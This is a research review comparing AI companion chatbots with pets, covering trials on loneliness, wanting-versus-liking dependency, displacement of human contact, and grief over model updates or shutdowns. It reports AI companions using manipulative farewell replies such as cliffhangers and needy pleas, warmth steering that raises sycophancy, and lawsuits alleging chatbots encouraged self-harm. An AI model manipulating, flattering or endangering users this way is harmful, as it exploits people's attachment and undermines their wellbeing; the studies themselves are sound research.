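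*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly at any point in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their friends, family and community. Because 155 people completed the study, 78 in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A smaller effect in either direction remains possible.

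The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but participants reported only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. The chatbot could equally have made them want more of its company or notice what they lacked.

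People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 by the end of the trial), but they scored no differently on social health. Pet owners also believed in greater benefits than their questionnaire results showed. Few people in the trial found Replika hard to give up. Of those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% had kept using it after the study, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games.

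De Freitas describes a six-week trial with more favourable results, in which college students used an AI companion designed to support wellness. Compared with students who were not assigned the app, they became less lonely, felt more connected to their university and had better emotional and general well-being. This is the best sign so far that an AI companion can do more than briefly improve people's mood. But the comparison group was assigned no app, so the benefit could have come from the wellness advice, or from having something new to do, rather than from a relationship with the AI. An app that helps students feel part of their university may also serve quite different aims from one designed to be their best friend.

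In the largest trial, however, people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier than the control group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, split evenly between the two groups, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. People assigned to the conversations enjoyed them, but also became less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

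This matters more than another survey finding that heavy users are lonely, because the people asked to talk to AI were chosen at random. It is also evidence of displacement, since the conversations seem to have replaced some human company. Fréget suggests that the conversations may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, leaving a person a little less inclined to call somebody or go out to dinner.

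The harm may be small, since a trial this large can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, which nobody would notice in their own life. Many participants would presumably never have chosen to confide in AI, and having to do so every day may be worse than having a conversation they want. Even so, this large randomised trial is evidence against any company's claim that its product will make the general public less lonely.

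### Whether loneliness comes first

People who mention loneliness in reviews of AI companions tend to like the apps. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app an average of 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 from the others. These results suggest that lonely people seek AI companions, as some seem to seek closer bonds with pets. They are weak evidence of whether the apps relieve loneliness, since disappointed users may not write reviews.

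Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months to see whether loneliness or AI companionship comes first. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, as measured with a single question. Folk told 404 Media that isolation also predicted later chatbot use, and that both effects were small and about the same size.

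The results differed on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads to AI companionship is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. But the broader measure is also more stable, so it may take longer to show harm that is detectable within months by asking about isolation.

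Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Folk also declined to call the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and isolation. Someone whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by summer, whatever the chatbot said. The French trial avoids this problem and makes the less favourable reading of the panel more plausible. Over a similar period, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, linked sustained use of Character.AI to lower well-being.

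People with a deeper relationship with an AI companion do not seem to be much less lonely either. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 British and American users into five groups, from those who treated the AI mainly as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more people felt that their need for care, closeness and belonging was being met, but the groups differed only weakly in loneliness. As with pets, lonelier people may have formed closer bonds, which could hide a benefit. The survey does show how a user can sincerely describe a companion as close and caring while remaining lonely.

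### What each comparison can answer

Some of the conflict between these findings disappears once the comparison groups are set side by side.

| Comparison | What it tests | Result for AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as usual | Whether adding one to a person's life helps | Lonelier after 28 days in France; less lonely after six weeks with the student wellness app |
| A diary | Whether getting a reply adds anything to putting thoughts into words | More relief at once, but no difference after two weeks |
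| Word games | Whether it does more than a pleasant daily pastime | No significant difference over three weeks |
| A colder chatbot | Whether warmth matters | More relief at once |
| Another person | Whether it can stand in for human company | Similar relief after 15 minutes, but less after two weeks |
| A live pet | Whether it can stand in for an animal | None of these trials made the comparison |

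The last row is the most important for an argument from pets. The trials with robotic animals come closest to filling it, but those robots did not hold conversations. De Freitas and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which neither animal therapy nor robotic pets significantly reduced loneliness, along with more promising studies of older adults. It would not be hard for an AI companion to outperform interventions with such mixed results, and doing so would not prove much about how it compares with a dog that someone has lived with for years.

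The findings for AI companions broadly resemble those for pets. People feel slightly better during or just after contact, lasting benefits are hard to find, and lonely people may be more drawn to the bond. The effects also look similar in size. The Dutch and Belgian owners' positive mood differed by about 6% of the scale between no interaction and maximum interaction with the pet, and a daily conversation with Jessie reduced loneliness by about 6% of its scale.

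That match is mostly a coincidence, since the figure for pets is only a correlation with mood, while the figure for Jessie comes from an experiment on loneliness. The evidence that AI companions cause momentary relief is therefore better than the evidence that pets do. The relief probably has a different source too. People felt that Jessie understood what they had told it, whereas a cat can offer warmth, touch and acceptance without understanding what its owner says.

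The lack of lasting benefit also means different things for pets and AI companions. Studies of pets cover years of ownership, but selection effects make their results hard to interpret. The AI trials avoid selection effects, but they cover only a few weeks of use by people who may not have wanted a companion at all. If a bond takes months to form, a three-week trial could miss its benefits or harms.

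Researchers could compare AI companions directly with pets without giving dogs to people who don't want them. They could recruit people who want a dog but agree to wait, and randomly give half of them an AI companion. They could then compare loneliness over the following months in that half, the half without one, and people who had just got a dog.

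## Attachment and dependency

Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening, for relief that fades by the next day, may be using it sensibly or may be losing control. Neither the number of conversations nor sadness at missing one shows which. The argument from pets holds only if the drawbacks of attachment to an AI companion are acceptable, which depends partly on how often attachment turns into dependency and whether design makes that more likely.

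### Wanting and liking

Addiction researchers such as Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish wanting from liking. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave the next cigarette while barely enjoying it. Dependency, in the sense defined earlier, is wanting without matching pleasure or benefit.

Reliance differs from dependency because a person who relies on something still gets real help from it. Habit involves hardly any desire, as when someone opens an app at bedtime because they always do and would barely notice if it were gone. Ordinary attachment includes distress at separation, so missing someone is not in itself a sign of dependency.

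A blind man with a guide dog needs it more than most owners need their pets, because without it he might be stuck at home. This reliance isn't dependence in the sense addiction researchers use, because the dog gives him just what he wants from it.

A woman who hurries home to her cat and turns down weekends away is attached rather than dependent, as long as she still enjoys its company. Once the cat is old, incontinent and bad-tempered, she may get little pleasure from it and still get up at night to give it medicine. If we judged only by the gap between desire and reward, she would seem dependent, but she gets up because the cat needs her, not because she craves its company. Any sensible test of dependency therefore has to exclude what people do for someone else's sake.

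A man who talks to a chatbot every night may rely on it without being dependent, for example if twenty minutes of conversation helps him settle for sleep. He is dependent if he stays up for conversations that now bore him and has tried to stop. A company couldn't distinguish these cases if it knew only that he logged in every night.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, make a similar distinction. They define overreliance as emotional reliance on AI that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and they record harm separately. They studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. People who donate their conversations may not be typical, and some harm does not appear in a transcript.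 Still, a company that treated every such behaviour as evidence of harm would usually be wrong.

### A month with warmer and colder AI

Kirk and colleagues designed their British trial to look for a gap between wanting and liking. Of the 3,534 participants, 2,028 had conversations of five to ten minutes over four weeks, and 1,506 had a single session and answered questions a month later. All of them used a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose inner workings researchers can inspect and alter.

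A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues looked for another list of numbers, called a steering vector, that would push this internal state towards relationship-seeking. They trained it on about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. Training adjusted the vector until adding it at layer 31 made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The researchers could then set the dose with a single number:

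steered state = ordinary state + dose × steering vector

The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with the model behaving as usual at 0. A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can get a model to drop it by asking for a different manner. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for steered models.

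Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. In tests that used slightly stronger steering than the trial, the sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Flattery may therefore explain some of the trial's results.

The main results compare people who had the warmer versions (doses above 0) with people who had the colder ones (doses below 0). Unless marked otherwise, differences are in points on a 100-point scale.

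| Outcome | Warmer minus colder AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, averaged over the month | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference |
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
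| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Over the month, the gap between how engaging people found the warmer AI and the colder AI shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 points in the twentieth. Slightly more than half of that change came from people finding the colder AI more engaging, as its ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. Ratings of the warmer AI fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in total, so its users became a little bored with it rather than disillusioned.

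By contrast, wanting increased. Separation distress rose in every group, and faster with the warmer AI. Participants also felt less understood from week to week, especially with the warmer versions, whereas old friends usually understand each other better over time, even as the novelty fades. However, most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect sadness at a last conversation rather than a craving that built up over the month.

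Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment by whether participants chose to say goodbye to the AI. At the end, they could finish at once or spend extra time, unpaid, saying goodbye. 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who left. But people with warmer AI were not significantly more likely to say goodbye, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. This test therefore supports the link between warmth and attachment less clearly than the questionnaires do.

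Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.3. A company that keeps adjusting its AI to maximize engagement would therefore probably end up near the dose that also produces the most separation distress. Giving the AI a memory, in the form of summaries of earlier conversations, had little effect on attachment and no effect on how much people liked it.

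The extra attachment brought no detectable improvement in health. For emotional health, the estimate rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to debate government policy. The warmer AI improved people's mood during conversations, but that benefit shrank over the month.

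### What "one in 23" means

In the trial, for every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking AI, one extra person showed signs of dependency. To get this figure, Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by separation distress.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
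| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less had what the researchers call the dependency profile. They then calculated a figure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the profile in the exposed group − share in the comparison group)

A result of 23 means that the share of people with the profile differed between the two groups by 1 ÷ 23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with the warmer AI had the profile, compared with 21% of those with the colder AI. That is about six in every 23 people with the warmer AI and five in every 23 with the colder one. The result does not mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent, or that the other 22 are fine.

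The effect was larger when people also talked about emotional topics, as users of AI companions often do. By the same calculation, about 27% of these people had the profile, compared with about 18% of those who debated policy with a colder AI, or one extra person in 11. The evidence for this difference is stronger (p = 0.002), but it combines the effects of the AI's manner and the topic.

The figure of one in 23 is quite uncertain. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase, which gave p = 0.025. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.05, and by a rough calculation the true figure could be between one in 12 and almost no extra cases. The classification also used only the direction of each change, not its size, so somebody who became slightly sadder and slightly less entertained each week counted the same as somebody who thought about the AI constantly. About a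 fifth of people had the profile even with an AI made deliberately cold, which suggests that the profile often reflects mild boredom with a daily task and mild regret when it ends.

The trial shows that a company can increase attachment by changing the AI's manner, without making its users any healthier over a month. It doesn't show how a warm companion compares with an ordinary assistant, because the comparison group used AI that was colder than normal. The researchers also paid members of the general public to have short conversations. Someone who has chosen an AI companion and talks to it for three hours a night could fare much worse, or could benefit much more.

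### Heavy use and lost time with other people

In their four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence by asking participants whether they felt distressed when away from the chatbot and whether they felt they needed it. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores.

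But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28, and someone might talk for longer because they were having a bad month. The results are less alarming for the features that the researchers assigned at random. An early version of the paper reported that people using voice were less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time each day. But voice itself led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can produce a misleading difference. The revised paper's abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

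An AI companion can also harm people who don't crave it, by taking up time they would have spent with other people. The best evidence for this is the French trial described earlier, in which people assigned to daily AI conversations saw less of their friends and family. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect over a longer period, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

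Each standard deviation of more intense chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. The indirect link is the product of the two, a loss in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would notice.

Even this small link may not mean that chatbots displace time with other people. Zhang and colleagues asked about that time only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether chatbot use or lack of company came first. Someone may talk to chatbots more because their friends have moved away. The panel also lost 63% of its members, mostly because they had stopped using the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they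 had measured, but those who left may have differed in other ways.

About a quarter of the participants who returned to the panel had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had used it mainly for companionship were no less likely to have stopped than the others. This counts against the idea that AI companionship is especially hard to give up.

AI use can displace human contact even when the user feels no affection for the AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the AI. Their mood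 and general well-being did not improve significantly.

All the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and they knew which group they were in. 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. But taking AI away increased time with people, which fits the French trial, where adding AI conversations reduced it. A company can't prevent this displacement just by making its AI less lovable, because a plain, useful assistant can also remove reasons to talk to someone.

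### Appeals not to leave

De Freitas uses the term "caregiving capture" for when an AI companion's pleas to stay trigger the user's urge to give care. He suggests that this might also reduce the user's contact with other people, because someone who gives care to an AI may have less left for friends and family.

Some users feel responsible for their AI companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* includes a post from a Replika user who worried about what would happen to "my friend" if they could no longer talk to her. Other users described guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting their companions. Even a crude simulation can provoke such feelings. In the 1990s, children became upset when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect.

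The evidence that companies exploit these feelings comes mainly from an audit by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps and counted those that used emotional manipulation:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
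| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

De Freitas's later account that all five platforms used such tactics omits Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) also excludes Flourish. Across all six apps, the share was 31%. The omission matters because Flourish shows that a company can build an AI companion that lets people leave without such tactics.

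The "users" in these farewells were GPT-4o, an AI model, although the paper's abstract describes the farewells as real. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the app before saying goodbye. The app's replies were genuine, but on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some of those may have been designed to be possessive. In three sets of human conversations with chatbots, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye, though the share was higher in long conversations.

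De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. All five kinds of manipulative message tested kept people longer than the neutral one.

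These results support the charge of manipulation better than they support caregiving capture. The plea most like a cry for help added the least time, and guilt did not explain any of the effects. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, either. Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger led people to write more, often to tell the chatbot off. But few people would feel much duty to a chatbot after fifteen minutes. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on people who are already attached, which would need to be tested on long-term users.

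Market pressure may lead companies to drop the crudest tactics, such as needy pleas, but keep more effective ones, such as cliffhangers. In another experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The needy plea raised the average rating from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the cliffhanger made no significant difference.

### When the need is real

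Pets also try to keep their owners with them, and meeting their needs can burden an owner far more than spending an extra minute in an app. Spitznagel and colleagues (2017) compared 119 owners of seriously ill dogs and cats with 119 owners of healthy ones. The owners of sick animals reported a heavier burden, more stress, more symptoms of depression and anxiety, and a poorer quality of life. The comparison can't show that the illness caused all of these differences, but that explanation is plausible.

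Some pet owners postpone hospital treatment because nobody else can look after the animal. Some homeless people refuse a place in a shelter that won't admit their dog, and some victims of domestic violence stay in a dangerous home because they fear what would happen to a pet left behind. Many residents refused to evacuate without their animals during Hurricane Katrina, and in 2006 the US Congress passed a law requiring emergency plans to provide for pets.

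An AI companion imposes few burdens of this kind, because a phone can go with its owner into a hospital or a shelter. Anyone who defends pets but condemns AI companions for making demands has to accept that pets demand much more, and that people sometimes risk their lives for their pets.

An owner who stays home with a sick dog spares it pain and fear, whereas an AI companion, as far as anyone knows, only simulates its needs. A dog's needs also have limits that its owner can learn, but the maker of an AI companion can have it simulate a new need just as the user tries to leave.

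When a shelter turns away a man because he has a dog, the humane solution is to let the dog in too. No similar accommodation is needed for an AI companion's simulated distress, because the company can remove it without making anyone suffer.

### Severe harm

Average effects on the general public are a poor guide to the effects on the people at greatest risk. Suppose an AI companion seriously harmed one user in 100,000. A trial of 2,000 people would almost certainly include no such case, but there would be 280 among Character.AI's 28 million active users.

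The publicly known cases have mostly emerged through lawsuits. In the best known, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI character, withdrew from other activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. He died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, announced a case in October over the death of a 15-year-old. Adults have sued too. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

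These are allegations, and by 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published on an app maker's website. Character.AI has settled cases against it, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. The claims also concern different failures, and not all of them are evidence about dependency. A chatbot that endorses a delusion, for example, can do serious harm to someone who has no attachment to it.

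There is better evidence that AI companions can fail people in a crisis. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to users who mentioned depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm. He also cites a survey of Replika users in which 3% said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of them would have found help elsewhere. Still, it would be wrong to count the deaths and ignore these reports.

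None of this evidence shows how often severe harm occurs, and the least is known about minors. Kirk's trial and the Character.AI panel included only adults, so their mostly small average effects are not evidence that an attachment-seeking companion is safe for a fourteen-year-old.

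## Grief when a pet dies or a companion is changed or withdrawn

Attachment leads to grief when the bond ends, even for people who never become dependent. Most dogs and cats die long before their owners, so anyone who gets one can expect this loss. Users of AI companions can lose theirs too, but usually because a company has changed or closed the product.

### How severely people grieve for pets

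Psychiatrists diagnose prolonged grief disorder when someone longs for a dead person, or is preoccupied with them, so intensely and for so long that it is disabling. Both main diagnostic manuals restrict the diagnosis to grief over a human death. In *No pets allowed*, Hyland and Calvache (2026) tested whether the same symptoms can follow the death of a pet. They asked 975 UK adults which deaths they had experienced, which one had distressed them most, and which symptoms of grief over that death they had felt in the past week.

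Of the 295 people who had lost both a beloved pet and a person, 62 (21%) said the pet's death was the most distressing. For some of them, the only person who had died may have been a cousin or an aunt, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of owners would mourn a dog more than a partner or a parent.

The rate of prolonged grief disorder varied with the loss that people found most distressing:

| Most distressing loss | Share who met the criteria |
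|---|---|
| Child | 21.3% |
| Parent | 11.2% |
| Partner | 9.1% |
| Sibling | 8.9% |
| Other family member | 8.3% |
| Close friend | 7.8% |
| Pet | 7.5% |

Pet loss had the lowest rate of the disorder of any loss in the survey, by a small margin. The 7.5% represents about six people, so the true rate could be from roughly 3% to 15%. The 7.5% also applies only to people whose worst loss was a pet. Of all 318 people who had lost a pet, about 2% had the disorder because of it.

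Hyland and Calvache also report that people who had ever lost a pet were 27% more likely than others to have the disorder in response to any death, but the difference was not statistically significant (relative risk 1.27, uncertainty range 0.84 to 1.93). The comparison group also included 154 people who had never lost anyone, human or animal, and so couldn't have the disorder. The published figures imply that about 32 of the 318 people who had lost a pet had it (10.1%), compared with 52 of the 657 others (7.9%). Leaving out those 154 people raises the second rate to 10.3%, and the extra risk disappears. The paper's estimate that losing a pet accounts for about one in twelve cases in the population depends on that extra risk, so it has little support.

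The survey is better evidence that grief for a pet is the same kind of grief as grief for a person. The same symptoms tended to occur together in both. That is a fair argument for letting doctors diagnose the disorder after a pet's death, even if few owners would qualify.

People who are more attached to a pet tend to grieve more for it. Wu and Song (2025), in *The Relationship Between Pet Attachment and Pet Loss Grief in Chinese Undergraduates*, found a correlation of 0.54 between attachment strength and grief among 160 students. This is far stronger than the correlations of 0.13 and 0.16 between attachment and distress in owners of living dogs. But the students had lost their pets six years earlier on average, and someone who still misses a dog may remember the bond as closer than it was. Even so, a company that makes its users more attached should expect them to grieve more if the companion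 is changed or withdrawn, whether or not the bond has helped them.

The average effect of losing a pet may be small. In the Hungarian panel described earlier, Mokos and colleagues found no effect on well-being among 75 people whose households lost one. Many of these people were not close to the animal. Of the 28 whose household lost a dog, ten had rated it as not important to them, and none had rated it as their most important relationship. The survey also counted giving a pet away as a loss.

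A sample of 75 could reliably detect only an average fall of about a third of a standard deviation or more. If the scores of 7.5% of the owners fell by two standard deviations, a very serious decline, the group's average would fall by only 0.15 standard deviations. A few owners could therefore grieve severely without a detectable change in the average, and the same would be true of AI companion users.

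### Guilt, recognition and continuing bonds

Owners often have to decide when their pet will die. *Learning to Live Without Him in My Home* (Kogan, Currin-McCulloch and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 802 American owners who had recently made end-of-life decisions for a dog or cat. Most of the animals (94.4%) were euthanised, and 34.8% of the owners reported regret. Many worried that they had acted too early or too late. One described a dog that seemed better, and very happy, on the day of the appointment. Nearly a third felt rushed, and 17.3% had less than 24 hours to decide. The survey reached owners through companies that specialise in end-of-life care, so owners with less help may have more regrets.

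Grieving owners may also get little sympathy. The bereavement researcher Kenneth Doka coined the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief that other people don't acknowledge or support. *The Impact of Continuing Bonds Between Pet Owners and Their Pets* (Hughes and Lewis Harkin, 2022), a review of the research, reports that some owners of less popular animals described a double form of it, because other people found both their grief and their affection for the animal strange. Health professionals may not help much either, since few have any training in recognising grief for a pet, according to *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* (Ngo, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

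Continuing bonds are the ways bereaved people stay connected to the dead, such as holding a small funeral, keeping a collar or talking about the animal. Hughes and Lewis Harkin found that these bonds comforted some owners but made others' grief worse, particularly when other people didn't take the loss seriously. Wu and Song similarly found that students who deliberately thought about their loss grieved less if they had strong continuing bonds and sympathetic company, and more if they had neither.

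Some owners continue the bond through another pet. Hughes and Lewis Harkin found no conclusive evidence on whether this reduces grief or only delays it. The same uncertainty applies to people who try to rebuild a lost AI companion.

### When an update changes the companion

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and many users found the new model colder.

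In a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and colleagues used both changes as natural experiments. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

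These percentages are shares of posts, not of people. In an earlier analysis of the Replika change, De Freitas's group found that the number of posts rose from 93 to 374 a day. Positive posts increased, but negative ones increased much more, from 23 to 141 a day. Much of the shift may therefore have come from upset users who posted more often or had not posted before. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still less than 1% of the total.

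The same analysis gives good reason to think the removal caused the outcry. Negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of the previous year, or after a different Replika update that June. The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classed as sad. The writers explicitly expressed sadness in 65 of them, and in 40 they connected it with having lost the companion altogether. So the software overcounted sadness, but a lot of the sadness was about losing the companion and not just a feature.

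Some users already feel very close to an AI companion before it changes. De Freitas's group surveyed members of Replika's online communities, who rated their relationship with Replika as closer, more supportive and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend. They rated only their relationship with a close family member higher. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they were probably more isolated than most people.

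In another survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things no longer existed and rated how much they would mourn each one. Replika scored 64 out of 100, behind a pet (75) but ahead of every other item, including a favourite car, app and video-game character. The list contained no people, so the survey doesn't compare Replika with a friend or a parent. The respondents came from Replika's own forums and were only predicting their reactions. Still, the ranking is a problem for the argument from pets. It suggests that losing an AI companion can cause grief close to that for a pet, and there is only weak evidence that either bond brings lasting benefits.

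### Whether it is still the same companion

De Freitas's group explains this grief by identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the updated companion is no longer the same individual. To test the idea, the researchers asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the earlier version. They then rated how much they would mourn:

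| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

An update that made the companion cold raised expected mourning by about 42 points when people could not return to the earlier version. In the researchers' statistical model, most of that increase was associated with the feeling that the companion had become someone else. The option to go back reduced expected mourning after a cold update but slightly increased it when the companion had not changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

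Users can feel a loss even when an update improves their companion. In a similar experiment, an update that made the companion better at understanding language raised mourning from 14 to 21 points. An update that let it talk to thousands more people at once, and be in love with hundreds of them, raised mourning to 40, although users agreed that this update made the companion technically more capable.

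An old dog may go deaf and become bad-tempered, but its owner can see that it is the same dog. A text companion has no body, so its identity depends mostly on its manner and memory. If its manner changes, a user can feel that they are talking to a stranger, even though the name and saved conversations are the same.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 27% of discussions in the Reddit forum for people with AI partners were about model updates and loss. Some users noticed small changes after only a short absence, and others tried to transfer their partner to another model.

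Users also complain about updates for reasons other than grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond, and an English-speaking user who objected that GPT-5 reasoned badly and contradicted itself. The paper's quotations are a selection, so they don't show which reaction was more common.

### When the companion disappears

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, questioned 58 users of the app Soulmate in the days before and after its developer shut it down in 2023. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. One man, whom Scientific American calls Mike, told Banks of his companion Anne, "I hope she can come back". Many users had prepared, often with their companion's help, by recording its personality so they could recreate it elsewhere.

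According to Syracuse University, a few users reacted with only disappointment, while others were deeply distraught. Banks warned that users may go through deep grief without support if other people don't recognise such losses as legitimate. This disenfranchised grief may be worse for users of AI companions than for pet owners, since many people who would comfort the owner of a dead dog would find it odd to mourn a chatbot.

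OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it for paying users after protests in August 2025, and then retired it in February 2026, so some users lost the same companion twice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, calling GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and its successors "cold" and "soulless". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) connects such reactions to earlier research on "technology bereavement".

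People also mourn machines that can't hold a conversation. *Abrupt Termination*, a newsletter article by the technology ethicist Casey Fiesler, gives the example of owners who held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs when Sony stopped repairing them in 2014. Owners could still use an AIBO until it broke and keep its body afterwards, whereas a companion that runs on a company's servers can vanish overnight.

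The largest withdrawal so far took place in China in July 2026, when a new rule on AI companions took effect. China's two biggest AI platforms, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down their customised characters after ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026) reports that messages of bereavement flooded Chinese social media. One user told Fortune (2026) that the shutdown felt like parents forcing a couple apart.

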